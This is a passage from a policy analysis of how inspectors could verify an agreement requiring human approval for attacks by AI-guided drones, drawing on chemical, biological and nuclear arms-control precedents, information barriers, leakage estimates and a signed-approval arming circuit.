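| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from 1970: agreements with various kinds of checking | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
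| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, and drones from 2006: no agreements |

The bottom right corner is called the "dead zone". Of its five episodes, only the one on biological weapons led to an agreement, and that agreement has no verification protocol. Military and civilian drones were easier to tell apart before 2006, but then cheap commercial models spread.

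AI weapons also fall in the dead zone, at least under an approval rule. Vaynman and Volpe compare military technology with civilian technology, but under an approval rule inspectors must distinguish two military uses of the same drone, which is harder. An inspector who finds an explosive charge knows that the drone isn't a crop sprayer. But the two military modes share a body, a factory and a depot, and an update can switch between them. The drone therefore scores low on all four tests, though a cap on armed drones would score higher.

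The drones are highly integrated even though they are a single type with a narrow job, because the technology inside them has many other uses. The company sells its vision software to farmers, and the state may use the same model in other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe point out that even an inspection of a civilian drone factory could reveal trade secrets about power systems and show an enemy which factories to bomb. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the gap between civilian and military uses of AI as unusually small.

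The drone's vision model has many uses, but the circuit that sets off the charge probably has very few. If inspectors could study that circuit without examining the vision model, the inspection would be more like a nuclear inspection. States accepted intrusive nuclear inspections partly because a visit to a reactor reveals little about the rest of the armed forces.

Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic, and expect efforts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges". They suggest managing how states use such weapons instead of what they own, and accept that other states could then respond only after the damage. The history they recount gives some hope. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights, and refused the inspections the Americans wanted. By the early 1970s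 its missiles were in underground silos and its space rockets had become larger and visibly different, so the United States stopped asking for inspections and the two sides agreed on limits. Civilian and military satellites, by contrast, became more alike. An army could choose to design its drones to be easier to tell apart.

The pattern in the 29 episodes is also weaker than it looks. Vaynman and Volpe count motor vehicles, which fall in the dead zone, as strong support for their theory, even though they list no attempt at an agreement. There may have been no agreement because nobody wanted one.

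### The least evidence for each claim

Inspectors have dealt before with permitted and banned weapons that look the same. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that were identical from the outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. The warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons, so inspectors used a radiation detector to tell the missiles apart without needing the warheads' blueprints.

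Fujimoto and Benz note that AI has no equivalent measurement. Negotiators can still work in the same way, by writing down each claim and asking for the least evidence that would support it. The table does this for the invented state. Nobody has tried the scheme, and the entries are inferred from the example. Some entries use a hash, a short code computed from a file. The code changes if the file changes, but doesn't reveal the file's contents.

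| Claim | Least evidence | What can stay secret | What doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state has no more than 5,000 armed drones | Serial numbers, counts at depots that inspectors pick, factory output | Sensor performance, suppliers, prices, names of units | Undeclared drones in a building that nobody visits |
| The drones run the declared software | Hashes from a random sample of drones | Source code, model weights | Matching hashes show that the copies are identical, not what they do |
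| No drone attacks without approval | Tests with a dummy charge on drones that inspectors pick, and the code that controls firing | Weights, training data, accuracy of the vision model, radio frequencies | A hidden trigger that the tests don't set off |
| Nobody has changed the software since the last check | New hashes, or a record that would show tampering | The software itself | A change made the day after the check |
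| The farming business does no weapons work | Coded staff lists for both businesses, and a log of who opened the military images | Customer lists, prices, farming software | Employees who carry ideas across in their heads |
| The university no longer holds the military images | A comparison of hashes of the 200,000 images with hashes of the laboratory's files | Unpublished results, the training method, students' notes | Cropping an image changes its hash, and a copy could be on a private laptop |
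| A person approved a particular attack | A time-stamped approval for that drone and that target | Video, the operator's name, orders for other attacks | A forged record, or an operator who approved without looking |

The third claim is the most important, and the company can support it while withholding many details. Inspectors need to know that the charge stays inactive without an operator's message, whatever the vision model outputs, so the company doesn't have to reveal how well the drone recognises a tank. The engineers could also send that message through a cable during the test to keep the radio frequency secret.

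Other limits would expose more than the approval rule. If the agreement allowed drones to attack armoured vehicles autonomously but never people, inspectors would have to find out what the vision model mistakes for an armoured vehicle, which an enemy also wants to know. This is a strong argument for the approval rule that has little to do with ethics.

The rows also depend on each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of rules for large-scale AI, describes a verification regime as only as robust as its weakest part. If the state has 1,000 undeclared drones, flawless tests on the 5,000 declared ones don't show whether the hidden ones wait for approval.

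Some evidence can't be provided without revealing secrets. Inspectors can't visit depots without knowing where they are, and an adversary could use a list of depots to choose targets. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, regards the trade-off in such cases as unchangeable. The state has to disclose something, though negotiators can shorten the list or restrict who sees it.

### Filterability

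A table of permitted secrets protects the inspected state only if the state can check that inspectors kept to it. Vaynman calls this "demonstrable control" over information. A camera with a fixed, low resolution gives a state more control than one whose resolution the inspectors could secretly raise. But the state will be reassured only if it can confirm that control, and inspectors may have to reveal secrets about how their equipment works to prove what it collects.

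*Proving the Negative*, published by Daley in August 2026, turned this idea into a requirement for whole verification systems. Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, calls it filterability, the degree to which evidence of compliance can be separated from other secrets in a way the inspected party can check. He wants the inspected party to be able to confirm what inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told. His example is a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs, but the requirement suits drones just as well.

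A film of a test flight is hard to filter because it mixes the answer inspectors need with details of the radio, the camera and the drone's handling. An information barrier, a device that measures something secret and displays only an agreed result such as yes or no, separates them much better. Nuclear researchers have spent years on such devices because they face the same problem. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) explains that inspectors need confidence that a warhead is real, while its owner needs to protect the design.

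Daley wants a technical body to specify what each method reveals beyond the claim being verified, test how much leaks when inspectors repeat their questions or combine the answers with other data, and limit how long inspectors keep the results. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. The work shows that engineers can measure leakage, but Daley cautions that it doesn't establish that secrets can be filtered out for a whole system facing a hostile state.

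He also argues that better analysis can lead parties to offer less access. Suppose the invented state gives inspectors the drones' maintenance logs, which seem harmless. A few years later, new software makes it possible to work out from such logs which radio parts fail in cold weather, so the state stops sharing them. Other governments now know less about what happens in the repair workshops, where somebody could also change a drone's software. They ask to visit, which the state likes even less than sharing the logs. The inspected party also has to worry about future software, because inspectors may keep today's data for decades.

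Better analysis doesn't always have this effect. Vaynman finds that technology makes agreements more likely when it improves what states can see from outside, since nobody has to grant access. Better satellites might let states count drone depots without a visit, but they can't show whether a drone waits for approval. To check that central rule, inspectors depend on evidence that the state hands over, and better software helps them infer more from all of it than the state wants. Daley's argument therefore seems stronger for drones than for the data centres he wrote about, which use enough electricity to be visible from outside. He supports the argument with history and reasoning instead of measurements.

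He expects filterability to slow the cycle but not break it, partly because governments must still agree on how much doubt they can accept.

### How much a yes or no gives away

Information theory gives a rough way to measure leakage. Suppose 20 sites, including depots, test ranges and the factory, each have an information barrier that answers one agreed yes-or-no question every week. The devices give 20 × 52 = 1,040 answers a year. Each answer carries at most one bit, so together they carry at most 1,040 bits, or 130 bytes, which is about one sentence of plain text.

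The answers probably reveal much less than 1,040 bits a year, because a predictable answer carries little information. If each answer has a 99% chance of being yes, independently of the others, it carries about 0.08 bits on average, and the yearly total is about 84 bits. A vision model with 50 million eight-bit weights contains 400 million bits. Even at the full 1,040 bits a year, copying it through these answers would take about 385,000 years.

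So the state needn't worry about losing the model this way, though smaller secrets could still leak. An encryption key often has 128 bits, so 1,040 bits could hold eight keys. A rigged device could encode a key in a pattern of false alarms, and the state would have to notice the pattern to stop it.

Honest answers can also reveal valuable information. Suppose the weekly question is whether all of a depot's declared drones are present. If the four depots nearest a border answer no in the same week, the neighbours learn from just four bits of information that an attack may be coming. They might welcome the warning, but the state might have been moving the drones to defend itself.

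The choice of questions matters as much as the number of bits. If inspectors could show the vision model any picture and ask whether it sees a tank, one answer could reveal that netting hides tanks from the model. Twenty freely chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish more than a million possibilities. An agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance and stop inspectors from changing them week by week.

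The time of an answer can also reveal information. If a device can answer at any minute of an eight-hour day, the time has 480 possible values and can carry up to 8.9 bits, almost nine times as much as the answer itself. Over a year that comes to about 9,300 extra bits. A slow answer might show that the site was busy or that new software was slowing its computer. If a device sometimes fails to answer, it has three possible outcomes instead of two, which raises the most information the answers can carry from 1,040 to about 1,650 bits.

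Releasing every answer at noon on Friday would remove most of the timing leak. Timing poses a related problem in AI data centres, where a cheating operator could use it to smuggle data out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a special gateway device, partly because checks on hashed data can't catch signals hidden in timing.

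Combining the answers with other data doesn't raise the 1,040-bit ceiling, but it can reveal a secret that the answers alone would not. Suppose a depot reports for three weeks that some drones are missing, which could have many explanations. If a satellite also photographs lorries travelling from the depot to the factory, and the company is advertising for radio engineers, a rival could guess that the state is replacing a faulty radio and that the drones still in other depots have the same fault. The inspected party can't prevent this by redesigning the device, because it doesn't control the satellite.

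### Who does the checking

How much a leak matters also depends on who receives the information. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would have each government test its own AI weapons against international standards. They argue that states could set these standards without disclosing sensitive details and use their own personnel for the tests. A voluntary consortium would update the standards and could also coordinate audits.

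National testing is the safest option for secrets. The company and the university would deal only with their own government, which may already know much of what they want to protect, and the state could start without waiting for a treaty. But the results would reassure a rival no more than the legal reviews that armed forces already run themselves. The proposed standards also concern whether a weapon identifies targets reliably and behaves predictably, and a drone could meet them while attacking without approval. If the consortium's audits used outsiders, other governments would have better evidence, but the state would then have to decide what the auditors could see, which is the problem national testing was supposed to avoid.

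Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reject self-checking for military AI. They want several parties to verify together, after agreeing which weights, code, training data and logs to share and how to protect them. The main advantage is that governments believe their own inspectors. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In 58 of the 61 mechanisms between two states, the parties inspected each other. Even in agreements with more members, the parties did the inspecting in 53% of mechanisms, while a body created by the treaty did it in 26% and an existing outside body in 21%.

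Inspectors who work for a rival government may also be spies. Vaynman writes that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence staff, and that both sides quietly accepted it. Two superpowers with similar secrets could treat that as a fair exchange, but in an agreement with 30 members, the invented state would have to trust 29 other governments. If its training method turned up at a foreign company, the state might never find out which government had leaked it. Fujimoto and Benz add that the parties would need a computing system they all trust to handle sensitive measurements, and nobody has built one.

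Inspectors from an international body would not report to a rival's defence ministry. The body could keep the raw data and tell governments only whether the inspected state had complied, which would also help small countries that have no AI experts to send. Large international inspection bodies already exist. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, counts about 3,000 verification activities a year by the International Atomic Energy Agency at more than 1,300 facilities. About 100 international civil servants do similar work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

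International staff could still pass secrets to their own governments, however. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the nuclear agency's inspectors for industrial espionage, according to Vaynman and Volpe. An international body may also be required to share what it learns. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on much more powerful AI, would require its technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Both governments may insist on that before they trust the body's conclusions, but a company in a third country would have little reason to expect the body to protect its secrets.

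A new body would also take a long time to set up, if states agreed to one at all. In September 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre reported that states made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Only two followed in the 2010s, and one of them, New START, expired in February 2026. The Uppsala study recommends that near-term agreements rely on two-sided oversight between a government and a laboratory, while states lay the groundwork for an international inspectorate.

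For the drones, a mixture seems best. The state's own technicians would handle the weapons and run the tests, so foreign inspectors would not touch the software. Inspectors from several other parties would pick the drones without warning and watch what the dummy charge does. This would give them the evidence in the third row of the table and little else. A small joint office would store the results and delete them on schedule. It would also need the power to settle disputes, because the inspectors will eventually disagree about what they saw, and neither the state nor its rivals can be trusted to settle the matter alone.

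## Conducting site visits that protect confidential work

A joint office for the drones could borrow many of its rules for visits from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has carried out thousands of routine inspections since 1997, including at private factories. Chemical companies worried about their recipes much as the drone company worries about its code. The convention also lets states request challenge inspections, but none had done so by late 2025.

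### Declarations and routine visits

In routine visits, OPCW inspectors check the declarations that member states make each year about which of their sites make or use certain chemicals. British law requires companies, universities and individuals working with certain toxic chemicals to provide information and admit the inspectors, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Officials deal with about 350 organisations a year. If a university had to declare its work on the drone, it would be doing what some chemistry departments already do.

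The OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by the end of August 2025 (OPCW, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, 2025). It completed 200 in 2025 and planned 210 for 2026, but its director-general cautioned that rising costs and poor security might prevent it from completing them all (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). Deutsch reported that by November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States hadn't paid (*US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026).

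Inspectors rarely visit a typical chemical plant. In 2025, 66 British organisations declared large-scale production of ordinary organic chemicals, and the OPCW visited three such sites. At that rate, each could expect a visit about once every 22 years. Only one of the three visits included chemical sampling, and all five inspections in Britain that year ended without unresolved issues. Industry evidently tolerates this level of inspection. But the invented state has only one drone manufacturer, which inspectors would visit far more often.

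Routine visits also check only what a state chooses to declare. In January 2016 the OPCW verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons Syria had declared. It could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and it now believes that more than 100 other locations may have been involved in the programme. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the same weakness in nuclear inspections. Early inspections focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, and governments greatly strengthened the system only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb.

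### Visits at short notice

Challenge inspections can cover sites that a state hasn't declared. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it. An agreement on drones should probably copy that voting rule, because the suspected state could block the visit by itself under the consensus rule used in Geneva.

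The deadlines below come from the treaty text in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. They apply to a site the state hasn't declared.

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country | The inspected state learns which site the team will visit |
| 12 hours after the team arrives | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
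| 24 hours after arrival | The state accepts the requested boundary or proposes another |
| 36 hours after arrival | The team is at the boundary |
| 108 hours after arrival | The team gets access inside |
| 84 hours of inspection | The visit ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |
| 72 hours after the team returns to base | The team submits a preliminary report |
| 20 days after the inspection | The inspected state receives a draft of the final report |

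The 108 hours include 36 for reaching the site and 72 for negotiating its boundary. With the minimum notice of 12 hours, the state can have five days to prepare. It has much less time at a declared site, with 24 hours to bring the team to the boundary and, for most industrial plants, no more than three hours for a briefing.

Five days is too long a delay when inspectors are looking for software. If an update takes 20 minutes per drone, 50 technicians can reload the software on all 5,000 in about 33 hours. Watching the exits wouldn't help much either. Inspectors may check goods vehicles on their way out, but the convention exempts employees and their private cars. That exemption makes sense if the evidence would fill a tanker, but an engineer could carry the software for the drone's autonomous mode out in a pocket.

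No state requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States asked for improvised missions instead, in Germany, Malaysia and the United Kingdom among other places. The political risks probably deterred them. A government that requests a challenge inspection accuses another of cheating, may have to reveal how it found out, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

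The OPCW documented chemical attacks in Syria after the country had joined the convention, and in some cases identified the Syrian armed forces as responsible, yet no member demanded a challenge inspection. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that the threat of an inspection deters cheating even if nobody carries it out. Preparations were also incomplete in May 2025, when 51 of the 193 members still hadn't named an airport or other entry point for inspectors.

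A yearly quota might work better. New START allowed the United States and Russia to each carry out up to 18 inspections a year at declared bases without accusing the other of anything. Each party to the drone agreement could have, for example, two short-notice visits a year without giving a reason, and keep challenge inspections for undeclared sites.

### Managed access and the inspectors' duties

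Once inspectors are inside, managed access rules let them answer an agreed question while the inspected party covers or removes unrelated secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the state may clear sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and stored goods, log off computers and switch off displays. It may ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all, and may use the same method inside a sensitive building. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

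The state may also limit chemical tests to checking whether a sample contains listed chemicals or the substances they break down into. If the plant makes a new painkiller, inspectors can confirm that the sample contains no nerve agent without learning what the painkiller is.

In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it covers is unrelated to the suspicion. For example, it can lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It may not use secrecy to hide a violation. But inspectors can't remove a cover themselves. If the state refuses to remove it, they can only note the refusal in their report, which must assess how well the state cooperated.

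OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits inspectors to the information they need for the inspection and forbids them to record unrelated information they come across. They sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave the OPCW, and they still may not disclose confidential information after that. The inspected state can have sensitive photographs and plans locked up at the site instead of sent to The Hague. Inside the OPCW, only staff who need confidential information may see it.

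Keeping files at the site is probably the best of these protections. The OPCW detected and blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails in the roughly five months before March 2026, along with an advanced malware campaign of a kind that can give attackers access to confidential information. A joint office for the drones would attract similar attacks, but hackers who broke into its systems couldn't steal files kept only at the site.

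The rules bar citizens of the accusing and inspected states from serving on a challenge inspection team, but they leave a gap by letting the accusing state send an observer. The observer can contact that state's embassy throughout, and the team must keep the observer informed of its findings. The inspected state decides how much of the site the observer sees. For the drones, the observer should wait outside the development rooms and hear the agreed results at the end of each day.

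### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no comparable system. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The talks never recovered after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, saying that it would do little to catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

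Commercial secrecy was a real obstacle to routine visits. American drug companies lobbied against them, whereas the chemical industry had largely supported the chemical weapons treaty. A chemist can test a sample for nerve agent without learning how to make the company's painkiller, but a few living cells from a drug company's production strain may be enough to grow the strain somewhere else. A drone's vision model presents the same problem, since anyone who copies it has the product.

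But commercial secrecy was only one reason for the collapse. The draft gave states the right to protect confidential information and made the head of the new organisation responsible for guarding it, much as the chemical treaty does. European governments with large drug industries were prepared to continue. The United States also had biodefence work to protect. In September 2001 it emerged that American agencies had secretly built a small germ plant from commercial parts to see how easily somebody else could do it. Several developing countries also wanted the protocol to loosen Western export controls on biological equipment, which the United States opposed. Daley lists all three disputes among the ordinary politics that contributed to the protocol's failure.

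Trial inspections suggested that the secrecy problem was manageable. Governments rehearsed visits at chemical plants before they finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in the 1990s Britain and others did the same at pharmaceutical sites. The British trials found that managed access could protect commercial secrets and still let inspectors do useful work. These results are encouraging, but the plants had volunteered and the inspectors weren't working for a rival.

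In December 2022, states set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification among its topics. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system. As of August 2026, the convention still had no standing international verification system. The lesson for a drone agreement is to settle the military exceptions and trade disputes early, because good confidentiality rules won't be enough if a major power dislikes the agreement for other reasons.

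### Devices that answer yes or no

Nuclear inspectors have gone further in checking compliance without learning secrets. The neutron test that distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 worked because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. Plutonium gives off neutrons that pass through the wall of a closed launch canister, and three warheads produce a different neutron pattern outside the canister than one does. Inspectors compared their measurement with the pattern expected from an SS-25.

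The inspectors did see the neutron readings, though, and more detailed radiation measurements can reveal a warhead's materials and design. An information barrier would hide the readings. In the 1990s the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work on a device that would check whether a closed container held more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium. It would measure the radiation, do the calculation inside a sealed box and show inspectors only a green or red light.

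The owner of a warhead worries that an information barrier will secretly record the measurements, and the inspector worries that somebody has rigged it to give a passing result. One solution is to build several identical devices. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take another apart. The device that measured the warhead stays with the owner, so the inspectors can't take its data home. Britain and Norway jointly built and tested a prototype, but no arms control treaty has yet used an information barrier for routine inspections of warheads.

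States have accepted considerable intrusion under nuclear agreements, even without perfect devices. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that states have allowed inspectors and their equipment near sensitive information. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones. The drone agreement could likewise start with the depots and the factory, then add the development offices once both sides had some experience.

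### Inside the company

Suppose the parties reach that stage. Nobody has tried the visit described here, which adapts the chemical rules to the example.

The state has declared the factory, the drone team's offices and the student's six months at the company. Before the first visit, the company, the state and the joint office sign a facility agreement like those used at some chemical plants. The agreement lists the rooms inspectors may enter, the records they may read and the equipment they may use.

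The company gets 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. Within the first hour, it calculates a hash of every file on the drone team's computers and sends the list to the joint office. The company can then spend a day clearing desks and negotiating access, but if anyone replaces a file during that time, its hash will no longer match. The company could still hide an incriminating file by leaving it off the list, since the hashes only reveal changes to listed files.

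| Place | What inspectors do | What stays covered |
|---|---|---|
| Drone team's code room | Read the code that controls firing on a computer with no network connection | The vision model, and code for navigation and radio |
| Factory floor | Compare serial numbers with the declaration and see how software gets onto each drone | Machine settings, suppliers' labels, drones for other customers |
| Server room | Check who has opened the 200,000 military images | The images themselves, customer data, network passwords |
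| Farming software office | Look in from the doorway and check a coded staff list | Screens, prices, product plans |
| University laboratory | Compare hashes of the military images with hashes of the laboratory's files | Notebooks, draft papers, the new training method |

The rules for chemical weapons inspections let a plant log off its computers, but in an AI weapons inspection at least one has to stay on because it holds the most important evidence. One inspector reads the firing code while a company engineer works the keyboard. The inspector can ask to see any line of that code, including the lines that receive results from the vision model, but can't copy anything.

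Documents can help inspectors understand the code. The defence ministry's contract should state which attack modes it ordered, and the company's release log should give the date and purpose of each software version. The company may black out names, prices and performance figures. The inspectors then pick a few blacked-out passages at random, and one inspector reads them in full to check that the company hid only what it said it did.

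Interviews are more delicate because holding them in private makes them more useful to inspectors but also more likely to give away secrets. Chemical weapons inspectors may question a plant's staff, but in the presence of government representatives, who can object to irrelevant questions. An engineer who knows about a hidden autonomous mode is unlikely to mention it in front of an official from the ministry that ordered it. A reasonable compromise is to let inspectors choose whom they interview and ask questions from an agreed list. The employee could bring a lawyer of their choice, but no manager or official would be in the room.

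Phones, watches and personal laptops stay outside. If the inspectors want a photograph, a company employee takes it with the joint office's camera, and both sides look at the photograph before it goes into a locked cabinet at the site. The inspectors write in numbered notebooks. At the end of each day the company may mark anything it considers unrelated to the inspection, but it may not tear out the page. If the lead inspector disagrees, the page stays in a sealed envelope until a neutral person has read it.

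Choosing inspectors is hard because people who can read drone code have usually worked for a company that writes it, and many will want to do so again. The OPCW generally limits inspectors to seven years, so they have to think about their next job. The joint office should exclude anyone who has worked for a competitor in the past three years or owns shares in one, and it should pay departing inspectors to stay out of the industry for a year or two. These rules would be expensive and would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

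### The university and its student

The inspectors visit the campus only to find out whether the student brought the 200,000 military images back from the company. A university technician runs the hash comparison in front of them and shows them only the number of matches. If there are none, the inspectors ask the student a few questions about the six months at the company and leave.

The research group mainly worries that someone else will publish first. Before the visit, the student can deposit a hash of the draft thesis with the joint office, which records the date. If another group later publishes the same training method, the student can reveal the draft and prove it existed on that date. This doesn't show that the other group stole anything, but it helps in a dispute over who had the idea first.

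The inspection shouldn't delay the student's work. The joint office could have 30 days to request changes to a paper, and only to remove other parties' secrets that came up during the visit. After that, the student may publish. The inspectors' report would omit the training method unless they can't explain their findings without it, in which case the method would go in a sealed appendix until the paper appears. Inspectors who have seen the unpublished work should not review the group's papers or grant applications for the next two years.

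A doctoral student shouldn't need to understand any of this in detail. The university should appoint someone to do what government escorts do at chemical plants. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, instructs its escorts to protect a site's confidential information and clear up doubts during the inspection.

### Reports, disputes and leaks

The chemical convention sensibly limits the final report to facts relevant to compliance. The inspected state can ask for unrelated secrets to be removed from the draft, and the inspectors' organisation decides whether to agree. For the drones, other governments would receive a few agreed answers, such as whether the firing code matched the declared version, and a list of anything the inspectors had asked to see but had not seen.

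Suppose the company refuses to open a locked cabinet in the drone team's office, saying it holds designs for another customer. The escorts and the lead inspector would have a few hours to work out a solution. If they failed, one person from a list all the parties had approved in advance would look inside alone and say only whether the contents concerned the drones. If the state refused that too, the refusal would go in the report. Other governments would be entitled to draw conclusions from it, though it wouldn't prove cheating.

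The rules for leaks are the weakest part of the chemical precedent. The OPCW's director-general must investigate any breach that a state alleges. The director-general can discipline staff and, in serious cases, lift their immunity so that a court can try them. A special commission considers disputes between a state and the organisation, but the rules give companies no direct way to bring a case to it, and the organisation isn't liable for leaks by its staff. If an inspector sold the drone company's code to a competitor, the company would have to persuade its government to complain, and it might never receive compensation.

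An agreement on drones could do better with a compensation fund paid for by the member states. The company and the university should be able to claim from it directly, without proving which inspector was responsible. They would still need to show that the secret probably leaked through the inspection, which is difficult when hackers, former employees or suppliers could also have disclosed it. Complete records of who saw what would help both sides.

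Money would do little to repair the harm if a leak revealed how to jam a state's drones. The state would want to stop the visits until it knew what had happened, but a cheating state could invent a leak to stop them. The pause should therefore be short, perhaps 30 days, and apply only to the kind of access involved in the alleged leak. Inspectors could keep counting drones in the depots during the pause.

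### Software leaves no residue

Chemical weapons can leave residue that inspectors can detect months later, an advantage that none of these rules can give AI inspectors. In August 2025, OPCW inspectors took samples at an undeclared site in Syria, months after the government responsible had fallen, and one tested positive for a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. A deleted program may also leave traces on a disk, but an engineer can overwrite them or destroy the disk.

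Physical evidence can disappear as well. The OPCW planned to examine 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo and asked the Syrian authorities to keep them there. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said they had gone to a scrapyard for destruction a month earlier. The inspectors found parts there that may have come from the cylinders. If the invented company deleted its autonomous mode a month before a visit, inspectors might find nothing comparable.

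Even an intact program is harder to test than a chemical sample. Laboratory instruments can recognise sarin whoever made it, because the molecule is always the same, but engineers can write software for autonomous attack in countless ways. With a hash, inspectors can find only exact copies of a program they already know. Fujimoto and Benz judge that the methods researchers use to study what happens inside trained models can't yet provide evidence that AI experts would generally accept as conclusive.

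Chemical inspectors can also choose where to take a sample. Inspectors in the code room read the program that the company puts on the screen, and they can't tell whether the drones run it. They could copy every disk in the building, the nearest equivalent to sampling everywhere, but then they would also have the vision model, the farming software and the student's thesis.

A visit to the company can still reveal a contract for an autonomous mode, a gap in the release log or an engineer whose account doesn't match the records. To hide the mode, the company would have to keep its contracts, release log and engineers' accounts consistent for years. But for direct evidence of what the weapons do, inspectors themselves need to pick drones from the depots and test them.

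## Inspecting a weapon and detecting later changes to it

Specialists have disagreed for more than a decade about whether inspectors can examine a weapon and establish that it won't attack by itself. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) called it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option, and expected armed forces to reject the attempt as far too intrusive. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons, so they had no incentive to make a ban look unworkable.

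Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, added that even clearly written code can be very hard to interpret, and that a state might obscure or encrypt its code. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, shared Lamberth and Scharre's worry that a state could change the software soon after an inspection.

Mittelsteadt replied in 2021 that inspectors need to see only the parts of a weapon that govern the use of force. That would put fewer secrets at risk and leave less code to read, but it wouldn't by itself prevent later changes.

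### Open zones, closed zones and checkpoints

A drone has separate subsystems for navigation, communication, targeting and firing, which often run their own programs. Inspectors who want to know whether AI can fire the weapon therefore don't need to read the software that manages its fuel. Mittelsteadt argues that the pessimists instead treat a weapon as one block of software in which any unread line could secretly control the firing.

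Under this method, the owner divides the drone into two kinds of zone. Inspectors may examine the hardware and code in a verification zone, which should include everything that carries out an attack. A quarantine zone is closed to them and can hold the operating system, the vision model and anything else the owner wants to keep secret. In return, inspectors assume that every quarantine zone contains AI.

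Inspectors then start at the weapon and trace each command back to its source. The drone passes if an order to fire can come only from an open zone without AI and inspectors can trace it back to a person. If the order can originate in a quarantine zone, they can't verify the drone, because AI could be giving the order.

A checkpoint is a short program or circuit that controls which commands enter a verification zone. It checks where each command came from and blocks any that lack authorisation. Since every command has to pass through it, inspectors can concentrate on one small piece of code. Mittelsteadt's "centaur checkpoints" let some commands through and block others. For example, one could let an AI navigation program send target coordinates to the weapon, but not the order to fire. Designers can also separate two zones with an air gap, with no physical connection between them.

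### One drone that passes and one that can't

Approval mode needs a centaur checkpoint because the vision model has to guide the drone into the target but must not decide to attack it. The design below applies Mittelsteadt's principles to the invented drone. Its main addition is an arming board, a small circuit board between the drone's main computer and the explosive charge.

1. The vision model marks a vehicle. The drone sends the operator the image and a random number that the arming board has just generated.
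2. The operator presses a button on the control unit, which contains a signing chip. The chip produces an approval containing the random number and the drone's serial number. It adds a digital signature, a code that nobody can create without the chip's secret key.
3. The approval travels by radio to the main computer, which passes it to the arming board.
4. The arming board checks the signature and both numbers. If they are correct, it connects the charge for 60 seconds.
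5. The main computer steers the drone into the vehicle, and the impact sets off the charge.

The button, the signing chip and the arming board are verification zones, while the radio, the operating system and the vision model are in quarantine. The approval passes through the main computer, which inspectors can't examine, but that computer can't forge an approval because it doesn't have the secret key. If it fails to pass on a real approval, the drone won't attack. It also can't reuse an old approval, because the arming board generates a new number each time.

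To approve this design, inspectors would have to establish that the drone holds no copy of the key. The signing chip should create its own key and have no way to export it, and inspectors should watch technicians set up some of the control units. Inspectors also need to check that only the button can trigger the chip. Otherwise a program on the ground could approve every target the drone proposes.

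Now suppose the company saves money by running everything on the main computer. The firing code checks a stored value called "approved" and sets off the charge if the value is "yes". The radio software changes the value to "yes" when the operator presses the button. Inspectors can read the firing code and confirm that it checks the value. But the vision model runs on the same computer, under an operating system they aren't allowed to examine, so they can't rule out that another program also changes the value. Even if the state is complying, inspectors can't prove it by reading the firing code.

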